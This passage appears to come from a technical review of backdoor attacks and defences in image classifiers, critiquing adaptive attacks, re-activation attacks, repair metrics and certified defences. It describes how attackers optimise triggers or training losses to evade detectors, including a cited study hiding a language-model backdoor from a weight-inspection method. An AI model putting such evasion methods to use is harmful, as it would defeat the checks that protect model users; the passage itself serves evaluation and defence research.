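- **Prediction entropy.** Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, from 0 for complete certainty to 2.3 for ten equally likely classes. The defence uses it to decide how much each branch contributes to the combined prediction. The attacker raises the entropy on poisoned images so that the decoy does not capture the backdoor early.
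- **Learning in the decoy.** The attacker raises the decoy's loss on the target label, which leaves the main network to learn the backdoor.
- **Feature separation.** The attacker makes the internal features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones, so that the defence cannot pull them apart.

All three used CIFAR-10, a radius of 8/255 and ten epochs of surrogate training. The table gives the results in per cent and includes CBD's test for comparison.

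| Quantity under attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | ASR, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended | ASR, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (CBD) | 84.55 | 99.62 | 84.19 | 4.31 |
| Entropy | 88.23 | 99.99 | 94.49 | 0 |
| Learning in the decoy | 81.04 | 99.84 | 94.16 | 0.01 |
| Feature separation | 75.58 | 80.84 | 90.03 | 1.90 |

The defence appears to raise clean accuracy by 6 to 14 points, which is suspicious. Undefended ResNet-18 networks averaged 94.50% in Zhu and colleagues' other experiments, so the undefended figure of 88.23% here is too low for a fully trained network. The undefended figures probably describe the surrogates, which were trained for only ten epochs. In the decoy test, they certainly come from a model with both branches, where the trigger succeeded 99.84% of the time in the main branch and 55.59% of the time in the decoy.

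The fall from 99.99% to zero therefore seems to compare a surrogate that trained alongside its triggers with a fresh, defended model. The missing control is a fresh model trained on the same data without the defence. If that model's ASR were only 5%, the defence would account for little of the fall. CBD's test doesn't have this problem, because its undefended accuracy of 84.55% is close to the 85.37% of an ordinary model with the patch backdoor.

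Another difficulty with the feature test is that its printed formula compares each image with a perturbed copy of itself. That similarity is already at its maximum when the perturbation is zero, so an attacker who followed the formula literally would have nothing to optimise. Zhu and colleagues presumably compared triggered images with their clean originals.

### Did the disguise fail to transfer?

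Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to poor transfer. The attacker fits the perturbations to one surrogate model, and the perturbations lose their effect when the defender trains another model from different random weights. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for CBD.

Optimising the trigger against the defence goes back at least to *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The defence first learns image features without labels, which tends to place a triggered horse among the other horses. The attacker therefore optimised a trigger on a trained network to make poisoned images form their own cluster. The trigger had no size limit and could replace the whole image. Its attack success rate was 99.70% without the defence and 1.02% with it.

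In the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, the backdoor apparently transferred well, since undefended models learned it almost perfectly. If their explanation is right, only the disguise failed to transfer, meaning that the poisoned images were slow to learn, or formed their own cluster, on the surrogate but not on the new model.

The decoy test provides some direct evidence for this. Zhu and colleagues observed that the new model's decoy still absorbed the poisoned images early in training, although the surrogate's decoy had difficulty doing so. More of the backdoor stayed in the main network in the feature test than in the other two tests, so part of that disguise may have worked on the new model too.

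Perturbations of this size don't always transfer poorly. Tao and colleagues' perturbations weakened networks later trained on them, but only when most of the dataset was perturbed, which a backdoor attacker usually can't arrange.

### How far could the search move?

The perturbations may also have been too weak to disguise anything. If Zhu and colleagues' three steps of 0.001 were signed steps on a colour scale from 0 to 1, each search could change a value by at most 0.003, which is a tenth of the radius and less than one of the 255 increments between black and full brightness. CBD's test used five steps of 0.002, which cover about a third of the same radius.

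The searches could still get further if each epoch continued from the previous epoch's perturbation. The pseudocode for CBD's test does this by overwriting the poisoned images after every step. Zhu and colleagues model their test on CBD's and mention a "cumulative perturbation", which could mean one that builds up across epochs or only over the steps of a single search.

If their perturbations accumulated, ten epochs of 0.003 steps would allow a total change of 0.03, almost the full radius. A value would change that much only if its gradient kept the same sign in every epoch, and the sign could flip because the surrogate changes between epochs. If the sign were random in each epoch, the typical total would be 0.003 × √10, or about 0.0095, which is 30% of the radius.

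The printed formula raises another doubt, because it multiplies the step size by the gradient rather than by its sign. For such a step to move as far as a signed one, the gradient's entries would need an average absolute value of about 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.001 in their best directions would then raise the entropy by about 3.1, but the entropy of a ten-class prediction can't exceed 2.3. Unless the gradient changes abruptly within that distance, raw-gradient steps must be much shorter than signed ones. The formula also clips images to the range from 0 to 255, where a step of 0.001 would be negligible. The code may well use signed steps on the usual scale, since PGD is the stated method in both papers.

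A tester could distinguish weak search from poor transfer by training a second surrogate from scratch and measuring the targeted quantity, here the entropy on poisoned images, on both surrogates. If the entropy is high on the first surrogate but no higher than usual on the second, the disguise failed to transfer. If it is no higher than usual on either, the search was too weak. If it is high on both and the defence still works, the defence depends less on entropy than its designers thought, which would be the most encouraging result.

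### Ordinary triggers that did better

An adaptive attack can refute a claim of robustness but can't prove one, because a failed attack rules out only the perturbations that its search found. Pan's experiments included models that resisted three PGD steps but broke under ten, which shows how misleading a short search can be. Abbasi and colleagues recommend evaluations that account for the attacker's knowledge to avoid overstating robustness, but even these can overstate it if the attack is weak.

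CBD shows that passing one set of tests is weak evidence that a defence works. Zhu and colleagues retested it on ResNet-18 against ten attacks, none of them optimised against CBD, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was 34.73%. The WaNet warp succeeded 79.71% of the time, compared with 4.24% in the original experiments on a smaller network. However, they were promoting a rival defence, so they had little incentive to tune CBD well.

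*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) questions CBD's assumption that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary features. It finds no consistent evidence for this in models that start from a pre-trained network. In one setting, the model learned clean images faster than images with a blended trigger. CBD's throwaway model would then capture ordinary features instead of the backdoor, even if the attacker did nothing to evade the defence.

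The decoy defence also depends on the size of the decoy. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's ASR was 1.33% with the standard two-block decoy, 81.71% with one block and 80.41% with three. Zhu and colleagues explain that a small decoy can't capture a complex trigger, while a large one becomes so confident that the weighting sends the poisoned images back to the main network. They expect that optimised triggers with more complex content may challenge the defence, and adding faint noise to a trigger doesn't test this weakness.

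### When the attacker trains the model

Poor transfer protects the defender only if the defender trains the model. An attacker who supplies a finished model can optimise the exact weights that the defender will inspect.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on a method for finding trigger phrases in language models. The method compares a suspect model's weights with a trusted model's, without running the suspect model. It scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on it, relative to the same measure in clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase.

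Khilar then let the attacker add the trigger's score to the training loss, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. The method had found both triggers in this test without the added term, but it found neither with the term at any of four strengths. The backdoor still worked on every test prompt, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%. In another test, the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised the fact that those layers were untouched, and the method found none of 16 triggers.

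These experiments are small. The attack on the score used two trigger phrases and one training run per setting, and none of Khilar's main models has more than half a billion parameters. The attack also hid the trigger less thoroughly than the result suggests. In all eight models, the trigger no longer had the highest score overall, but it still ranked first in at least one of the ten places in the network that the method scans. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found it every time. Khilar does not offer this as a fix, because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would cause.

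A defence that searches an L-infinity ball fared better. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors in CLIP classifiers that an outside company has adapted to a customer's task. For each class, they search for a single perturbation of radius 4/255 that pushes 1,000 unrelated photographs into that class. They flag the model if the search succeeds unusually easily for one class. This method classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

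Jindal and colleagues' adaptive attacker trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger and to classify images correctly when noise slightly alters the trigger, so a search that finds only an approximate trigger should fail. The method still identified 8 of 10 backdoored models, compared with 9 of 10 before the adaptation. Jindal and colleagues rejected one detection because the reconstructed trigger worked on only 30.96% of images, below their 50% minimum, but they accepted another at 31.54%. Applying the minimum to both would reduce the count to 7 of 10.

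The adaptation also lowered the real trigger's success rate, from 99.04% to 64.07% on the classes used in training and from 96.70% to 48.02% on new ones. Jindal and colleagues conclude that any adaptation that reduces detection must harm the attack. One attack isn't enough to show that, and Khilar's attacker avoided detection without weakening the attack, although against a different kind of method. The attack on CLIP-Inspector also used random noise around the trigger, and a worst-case search would probably have been a harder test.

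### Training against the attacker's triggers

A defender can use adaptive triggers in training as well as in testing. The defender would plant a harmless backdoor in some images P, let a search optimise its trigger against the defence, and train the defence to cope:

$$\min_\theta\Big[L_{\mathrm{def}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}Q(\theta,\,x+\delta)\Big]$$

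Here L_def is the defence's usual training loss, λ sets the weight of the added term, and Q is a quantity the defence needs to keep low. For the decoy defence, Q could be the decoy's loss on the planted label. The search would make the planted backdoor hard for the decoy to learn, and training would make the decoy learn it anyway. The defender could then check that the main network ignores the planted trigger, a check that is impossible when the trigger is unknown.

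Searching for worst-case triggers during training, with 500 planted images and ten steps per image, adds 5,000 forward-backward passes to the 50,000 in a CIFAR-10 epoch. Zhu and colleagues used optimised triggers only to test their defence, so it is unclear whether training on them would help. It could weaken the defence, since a decoy that learns too readily also failed against WaNet.

Results from model repair offer some evidence that training on searched triggers works. Jindal and colleagues added the perturbation from their search to clean images and fine-tuned the classifier on the correct labels. This reduced the average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1% and hardly changed clean accuracy. The direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal, since fine-tuning on clean images alone left an ASR of 64.6%, random perturbations left 52.7%, and perturbations aimed at the wrong class left 47.0%. The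 repair also worked on the models from the adaptive attack, where the ASR fell from 64.35% to 4.23%. However, that experiment did not include a backdoor optimised to survive the repair.

### Why the last move matters

An attacker who studies a published defence can aim at a quantity or a kind of trigger that its designers did not train against. Let V(d, a) be the attack's success rate when the defender uses defence d and the attacker uses attack a. Then

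$$\max_a\min_d V(d,a)\;\le\;\min_d\max_a V(d,a)$$

The attacker's success rate depends on whether the attacker or the defender chooses second. Suppose there are two defences and two triggers. The first trigger succeeds 90% of the time against the first defence and 5% against the second, and the second trigger does the reverse. The attacker succeeds 90% of the time if they choose a trigger after seeing the defence, but only 5% if the defender chooses after seeing the trigger. If the defender instead flips a coin to pick a defence after the attacker has committed to a trigger, the attacker succeeds 47.5% of the time on average.

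When the attacker poisons the data, each side has part of this advantage. The attacker knows the published method, but the defender draws the random starting weights after the attacker has released the images. This draw acts like the coin flip, and it may be why disguises fitted to one surrogate failed. It protects less against an attacker who looks for a disguise that works on many surrogates at once, and none of the tests on image defences describes such an attack. When the attacker supplies a finished model, they set the weights after studying the inspection method, and the defender has no training run left to randomise.

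*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a formal game between an attacker and a defender in which the trigger is chosen at random before the attacker modifies the model. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of network from every efficient inspection.

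## How is robustness measured, and what do the figures leave out?

Most evaluations of a repaired model check whether the original trigger still works. A model can pass this test and still misclassify most triggered images, or respond to a slightly different trigger. Stronger tests search for the worst perturbation, but only a proof can show that no perturbation succeeds. Existing proofs cover very faint triggers or very small networks.

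### Four numbers for one repaired model

Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, but they do not all compute the ASR the same way. Abbasi and colleagues define it over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class, while Wei and colleagues leave those images out. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images are airplanes, so if airplane is the target class, a perfect classifier without a backdoor would have an ASR of 10% under the first definition and 0% under the second. Two papers that report 10% and 1% may therefore describe equally good repairs.

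Recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images classified correctly, shows damage that the attack success rate (ASR) does not measure. SAU trains a model to abandon mistakes it shares with the poisoned original. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut the blended trigger's ASR from 99.71% to 0.06%. However, the repaired model classified only 25.27% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.30% of clean images, so the trigger still roughly halved its accuracy.

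The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) combines the change in ASR with the change in clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ACC})+1}{2}$$

Here ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy after the repair, written as fractions. On CIFAR-10, SAU cut the blended trigger's ASR from 99.92% to 6.14%, a drop of 0.9378. Clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 90.96%, a drop of 0.0251. The rating is (0.9378 − 0.0251 + 1)/2, or about 0.956.

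A repair that changes nothing gets a rating of exactly 0.5, as Neural Cleanse did on the same model. A repair that made this model classify every image as "ship" would reduce the ASR to zero and clean accuracy to 10%. The model would be useless, but its rating would be about 0.58, higher than that of the unrepaired model.

The formula also leaves out recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images that the repaired model classifies correctly. Wei and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which removes suspicious neurons and then fine-tunes the network, against the WaNet warp on Tiny ImageNet. Fine-pruning scored 0.963, although the repaired model classified only 2.38% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 53.84% of the clean ones.

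### The original trigger and the worst one in the ball

All these figures except clean accuracy depend on the attacker's original trigger. A stricter test asks how often any allowed perturbation produces the target label t. If the trigger adds a fixed pattern τ that lies inside the ball, then for m images from other classes

$$\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i+\tau)=t]}_{\text{original trigger}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac1m\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=t]}_{\text{best shared perturbation}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i+\delta_i)=t]}_{\text{best perturbation per image}}$$

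A repair can bring the original trigger's success rate to zero and leave the other two high.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested an attacker who can adjust the trigger but cannot change the repaired model. They used PGD on 1,000 triggered images to find one shared perturbation that restored the target label while changing each colour value by at most 0.05, or about 13/255. They also ran a random search that uses only the model's output scores, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives average success rates in per cent over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

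| Model | Original trigger | Trigger plus PGD perturbation | Trigger plus random-search perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| Repaired with SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| Average over six defences | 16.98 | 93.92 | 59.93 |
| Clean model, never poisoned | | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The attack's high success rate on the repaired models is weaker evidence against the defences than it appears, because the same attack succeeded 85% of the time on models that had no backdoor to re-activate. Its success rate averaged only 8.9 points higher across the six defences, and that average includes Neural Cleanse, which had left four of the seven backdoors fully working.

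The attack's average success rate against I-BAU is no higher than against the clean models, partly because it succeeded only 21.78% of the time on the Input-Aware backdoor, compared with an average of 95.3% on the other six. SAU's models were easier to attack than clean models with PGD, but harder with the random search.

The evidence that a backdoor survives repair is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where PGD succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired models and 39.76% on clean ones. The random search succeeded 40.81% and 14.02% of the time, respectively. An evaluation that reports the worst-case success rate on a repaired model should therefore also report that rate for a clean model, because only the difference between them might come from the backdoor.

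Zhu and colleagues also computed a "backdoor existence coefficient" from activity inside the networks. They took the neurons that react most to the trigger in the poisoned model and measured how similarly those neurons react after the repair. They scaled this similarity in each layer so that the poisoned model scores 1 and a clean model scores 0, then averaged over the layers. For example, if the repaired model's similarity to the poisoned one is 0.7 in some layer and the clean model's is 0.4, that layer contributes (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5.

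The coefficient stayed high after most repairs but was relatively low for I-BAU and SAU. Models with higher coefficients were usually easier to re-activate. However, a repaired model starts from the poisoned model's weights, so the two would probably remain somewhat similar even if the backdoor were gone.

### Other patterns that reach the target label

Zhu and colleagues kept the original trigger and adjusted it. Abad and colleagues discarded it and searched for new patterns from the clean image. They first averaged the network's internal features over clean images and over the same images with the trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a "backdoor direction" d. For each image they then searched for the perturbation that maximises

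$$J=-\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+\beta\,\varphi(x+\delta)\cdot d$$

where φ denotes the features just before the final classification layer. The cross-entropy term rewards the target label, and the other term rewards moving the features in the direction in which the trigger moved them. The search used 200 signed steps with β = 1.

Abad and colleagues tested the direction by shifting the features of 100 clean images along it without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% after the full shift.

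They then attacked models repaired with either BAN, which fine-tunes a model while adversarially perturbing its neurons, or neural attention distillation (NAD), which trains a model to imitate a clean teacher. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, apparently for their default radius of 8/255.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
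|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blended picture | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet warp | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Even a defender who knew the trigger did not do much better. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the original trigger brought that trigger's success rate close to chance, except for Input-Aware, but many of the alternative patterns kept working. When Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned on the alternative patterns, a new search still succeeded at least 95% of the time for the patch, blended and warp backdoors on CIFAR-10. They computed the patterns used for fine-tuning once, beforehand, whereas I-BAU and SAU compute new perturbations as the model changes. The result therefore doesn't show that either method would fail in the same way.

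It is less certain that the new patterns use the planted backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers succeeded at about chance level on clean models, but they report no guided search on a clean model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a single shared perturbation succeeded against clean models 85% of the time, and a search tailored to each image is usually stronger. Zhu and colleagues used a larger radius and kept the trigger in the image, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but success rates of 63% to 87% could be normal for a model without a backdoor.

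The internal evidence is also open to doubt. The guided search maximises the shift along d, so a large shift is expected. Any perturbation that makes the network classify a horse as an airplane may move the image's features in a direction similar to d, since the trigger was planted to cause the same misclassification.

Their experiments show that an untargeted search can miss a backdoor entirely. On a CIFAR-10 model with the warp backdoor, untargeted PGD produced the target label for 1.03% of images, compared with 100% for the guided search at a radius of 32/255. Mu and colleagues had found that untargeted perturbations favour the target class, and it is unclear why the results differ. A tester who doesn't know the target label should therefore run a targeted search for every class.

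### When a weak search looks like robustness

A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. Every ball contains the zero perturbation, so a good search should never do worse than the unmodified trigger. Zhu and colleagues' random search failed this check on models repaired with NAD. The blended trigger succeeded 47.64% of the time unmodified, but 14.14% of the time with the perturbation the random search found. PGD reached 99.82% on the same model.

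PGD can fail because of gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes zero or misleading although successful perturbations still exist. Suppose a classifier scores "horse" 0.2 higher than "airplane", and the developer multiplies all its scores by 1,000. No prediction changes, so every perturbation that caused an error still does. But the gap between the scores is now 200, and in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of "horse" rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point, and the measured robustness rises to the level of clean accuracy.

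Several checks can expose such failures:

- More steps should raise the attack's success rate until it levels off. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, most settings passed 80% within 50 steps and gained little after 100. SAU's training search takes only five steps, so a five-step test would mostly repeat what the model has practised.
- Restarts help when success depends on the starting point. If a search breaks an image from 30% of random starts, ten independent restarts break it 97% of the time.
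- Attacks that do not use the model's gradients, such as random search or perturbations computed on another model, still work when the gradients are masked. If they do better than PGD within the same ball, PGD has failed.
- Larger radii should eventually defeat any model. At a radius of 0.5 the attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. If measured accuracy stays high there, the search is broken.
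- Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a result is luck. The conflicting results for I-BAU against the Input-Aware backdoor, with ASRs of 63.36% and 0.02%, suggest that a single run can mislead.

Zhu and colleagues' results for I-BAU and the Input-Aware backdoor show how hard the gradient check can be to interpret. PGD reached 21.78%, while a perturbation computed on models repaired with other defences reached 99.77%. The shape of the ball may explain the gap, because the transferred perturbation came from an L2 ball of radius 1, which allows much larger changes to a few pixels. Masked gradients would also explain it, but random search in the same L-infinity ball as PGD did no better, at 19.56%. The transfer results also appear to contain a copying error, since the figures for one defence, FT-SAM, match I-BAU's PGD results exactly for all seven attacks.

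In both studies, attack success rose with the radius of the ball, as expected. Zhu and colleagues found that it approached 100% on every repaired model. Abad and colleagues ran ordinary targeted PGD on a Tiny ImageNet model with a patch backdoor, and the attack's success rate rose from 34.49% at 8/255 to 73.22% at 16/255 and 93.20% at 32/255.

### The defender's clean images

A repair's score also depends on the clean images researchers use for the repair. In their 2025 study of clean data, Wei and colleagues ran each experiment five times. The table shows the average results for SAU on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor.

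| Clean images given to SAU | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the same dataset | 86.79% | 0.68% |
| Same dataset, brightness changed | 87.58% | 1.73% |
| Synthetic | 88.50% | 0.42% |
| Selected from ImageNet | 79.87% | 0.78% |

The ASR is low in every row, so it doesn't reflect the seven points of accuracy that the model lost with the ImageNet photographs. Plain fine-tuning lost even more, falling from 88.72% with the held-back images to 76.42% with the ImageNet ones. Synthetic images worked well for SAU here, but they worked badly for FT-SAM, another fine-tuning method, on Tiny ImageNet, where the repaired model had an ASR of 0.04% and a clean accuracy of 15.39%. If the poisoned model had started with an accuracy of 56.23% and an ASR of 100%, as in the earlier SAU experiments, the DER would still be about 0.80.

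Wei and colleagues' remedy reverses the adversarial search. Before the repair, they adjust each clean image within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 to *lower* the poisoned model's loss on the correct label, which makes the image more like the data the model was trained on. This raised FT-SAM's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 15.39% to 39.62%, with an ASR of 0.09%, and SAU's accuracy with the ImageNet photographs from 79.87% to 83.98%.

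The adjustment risks adding the trigger to clean images. For a clean image of an airplane, that would be an easy way to make the poisoned model more confident in "airplane". Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images did not behave like poisoned ones, and the ASR rose by at most about one percentage point in their main comparison.

### What a proof adds

A search gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) developed a training process that gives such certificates for poisoned data. It makes many copies of the training set, adds different random noise to each, trains a model on every copy and lets the models vote. If the vote is clear enough, the prediction is provably the same as it would have been without the trigger pattern in the training images. Both versions of the training data contain the attacker's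 false labels, so the certificate does not rule out errors caused by those labels.

The guarantee works because noise hides a faint pattern. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per value and the attacker adds a pattern of L2 norm 0.1 to one training image. An ideal observer who knew the pattern and saw the noisy data would correctly judge whether it was present only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the pattern in 100 images, the combined norm is 0.1 × √100 = 1, and the observer would be right 99% of the time. So the more images the attacker poisons, the fainter the trigger must be for the certificate to cover it.

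Weber and colleagues tested tiny triggers, with an L2 norm of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a one-pixel trigger of this size changes each of the pixel's three colour values by about 15 of the 255 steps. Spread evenly over the whole image, it changes each value by less than half a step, so saving the image as an ordinary picture file would erase it. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains perturbations with L2 norms up to 17 times as large.

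Weber and colleagues measured accuracy only on triggered images that fooled an ordinarily trained model, so that model scores zero. With the one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the vote among the defence's models was correct on 42.9% of these images and provably correct on 24.5%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was correct on 38.6% and provably correct on 15.9%. The certificates required 1,000 trained models for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, and every prediction uses all of them. To limit the computation, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 0.1% of the training set. Accuracy on clean images was 56.7%, about three points below ordinary training in the same setting.

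Defences without guarantees sometimes classify more images correctly than defences with them. On handwritten digits with the one-pixel trigger, RAB's vote was correct on 41.2% of the images and provably correct on 23.5%. Activation clustering, which removes training images with unusual internal activations, reached 64.3% but gives no guarantee against other triggers.

*RPP* (2026) offers the reverse guarantee, that it will detect a poisoned image if the trigger's L2 norm is *above* a computed threshold. Large triggers are easier to certify here because noise does not hide them. However, the threshold depends on a quantity that the method estimates from a calibration set, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

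Formal verification checks the trained network rather than the training process. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, asked whether any 3 × 3 patch, at any position, could make a network classify handwritten digits as a chosen label. The nine pixels can take any brightness, so this covers high-contrast patches, which usually lie outside a small L-infinity ball. For a given image and patch position, the method computes limits on every neuron's output that hold for all possible patches. If the target label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest, no patch at that position can succeed on that image.

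Pham and Sun began by checking the first 100 test images, omitting any that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target label. They proved for 455 of 510 combinations of network and target label that no patch works on *all* of the images checked. This does not rule out a patch that works on all but one.

An added statistical test is used to rule out triggers that work on most images. A trigger that succeeds on at least 90% of images has at least a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of succeeding on all five images in a random draw. If the verifier proves in clearly more than 41% of draws that no single patch works on all five images, such a trigger is very unlikely to exist. To rule out a trigger with an 80% success rate using ten images per draw, the verifier would have to succeed in more than 89% of draws, which takes more rounds.

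Pham and Sun applied this test to six networks with three or five hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons each. In the best setting, they verified three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The average time per label ranged from about half an hour to the ten-hour limit, even though these networks are tiny compared with a ResNet-18. The method also does not cover triggers that differ from image to image, except for simple cases that a formula can describe.

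In one network that Pham and Sun had trained only on clean data, the verifier found two patches that each made the network assign a particular label to at least 80% of images. Finding a trigger therefore does not show that an attacker planted it, although a proof that no trigger exists would rule out a planted backdoor of the specified kind.

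## Which triggers does an L-infinity ball miss?

An L-infinity ball limits how much any single colour value can change, so one large change puts a trigger outside it. Most small bright patches and many warps lie outside, however few pixels they affect. The experimental results only partly match this geometry. SAU failed against a warp that was too large for its ball, but it removed patches that lay much further outside.

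### Patches, blends and warps on one scale

The table compares several triggers on a 32 × 32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1. The blended pattern and the image under it are assumed to have values spread evenly over that range.

| Change to the image | Values changed | Largest change | L2 length | In the L-infinity ball of radius 0.2? | In the L2 ball of radius 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
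| Pattern blended in at 20% | nearly all 3,072 | at most 0.2 | about 4.5 | yes | yes |
| White 3 × 3 patch on black | 27 | 1.0 | 5.2 | no | yes |
| White 3 × 3 patch on light grey (0.85) | 27 | 0.15 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| White 6 × 6 patch on black | 108 | 1.0 | 10.4 | no | no |
| Half-pixel shift of a black-and-white edge | 96 | 0.5 | 4.9 | no | yes |

The blend and the small patch on black have similar L2 lengths, but the patch's largest change is five times as big. The L2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the patch's 27 changes of 1.0 give √27, or about 5.2. Zeng and colleagues set a bound of 10 for I-BAU, which allows the squared changes to add up to 100. A white 5 × 5 patch on black fits because its squared changes add up to 75, while a 6 × 6 patch needs 108. An L-infinity ball can contain a white patch on black only if its radius is at least 1, and a ball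 that large contains every possible image.

The same patch can be inside the ball for one photograph and outside it for another, because the size of the change depends on what the patch covers. A warp depends on the image even more, because it moves pixels instead of recolouring them. If brightness changes by g from one pixel to the next and the warp shifts the picture by s pixels, a pixel's value changes by roughly s × g. In a clear sky where neighbouring pixels differ by 0.01, a half-pixel shift changes values by 0.005. At a black-and-white edge, the same shift changes a pixel by 0.5, turning it mid-grey. A single sharp edge can therefore put a warped image outside the ball even if a person wouldn't notice the warp.

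These comparisons hold only if the code uses the same scale. Many programs first standardise images by subtracting the average colour and dividing by the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues note that the official code for the Input-Aware attack uses values from −1.99 to 2.13, and they reloaded the images on the 0-to-1 scale for I-BAU. A radius of 0.2 on the standardised scale equals only about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, and an L2 bound of 10 equals about 2.4, which is too small to include the 3 × 3 patch on black.

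BackdoorBench's *defense.sau*, the reference page for a public implementation of SAU, gives no pixel scale for the radius. The descriptions on that page are also shifted by one line, so the note on the size limit appears next to the setting for the search's starting point. Anyone reproducing a radius of 0.2 has to check how the code loads its images.

### The warp that survived

Wei and colleagues found that the WaNet warp's L-infinity size averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's images have four times as many pixels, and so more places for a sharp edge, which may explain part of the difference. SAU searched within a radius of 0.2 on both datasets. It removed the backdoor on CIFAR-10 but left it almost intact on Tiny ImageNet, and Wei and colleagues attribute this failure to the size of the warp.

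Their other experiments complicate this explanation. The table gives SAU's results against WaNet in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | Radius | ASR before repair | ASR after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10 | 0.2 | 89.73 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10 | 0.1 | 89.73 | 3.12 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10 | 0.2 | 99.49 | 85.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 5 | 0.2 | 98.36 | 81.75 |
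| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 10 | 0.2 | 99.85 | 2.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 5 | 0.2 | 98.98 | 1.44 |

SAU failed on PreAct-ResNet18 at both poisoning rates, so the failure is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. But it removed the backdoor from both VGG19 models. The warp should be about as large there, because its size doesn't depend on the network. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.1, the average warp also lay well outside the ball, but SAU still worked.

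Some evidence favours the size explanation. Five other defences, none of which searches a small ball around the image, cut the ASR of the PreAct-ResNet18 model with 10% poisoning to below 4%. One of them, which prunes neurons with unusual activity, cut it to 0.23% and lost only about half a percentage point of clean accuracy. The backdoor was therefore not especially hard to remove. I-BAU, which limits its perturbation, left an ASR of 94.86%, although it also failed against every other attack on that dataset.

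SAU has also failed in cases that trigger size cannot explain. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, it cut the ASR of the clean-label wave pattern SIG to 0.11% when the poisoning rate was 10%, but left it at 73.47% when the rate was 5%. On Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, the low-frequency trigger's ASR after repair was 0.97% at the 10% rate and 44.27% at the 5% rate. Each pair used the same kind of trigger and the same radius. A warp outside the ball is probably harder for SAU to remove, but the particular poisoned model seems to matter at least as much.

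### Why does SAU remove patches outside its ball?

A high-contrast patch lies much further outside the ball than the average warp, yet SAU cut the patch's attack success rate from 100% to 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet. The proof that adversarial risk limits backdoor risk applies only to triggers inside the ball, so it does not cover this result.

Wei and colleagues also ran SAU on CIFAR-10 with balls of other shapes. If the patch was a white 3 × 3 square on black, its L1 norm, the sum of all the changes, was 27.

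| Ball | Would it contain a white 3 × 3 patch on black? | Patch ASR after SAU |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, radius 0.2 | no | 1.53% |
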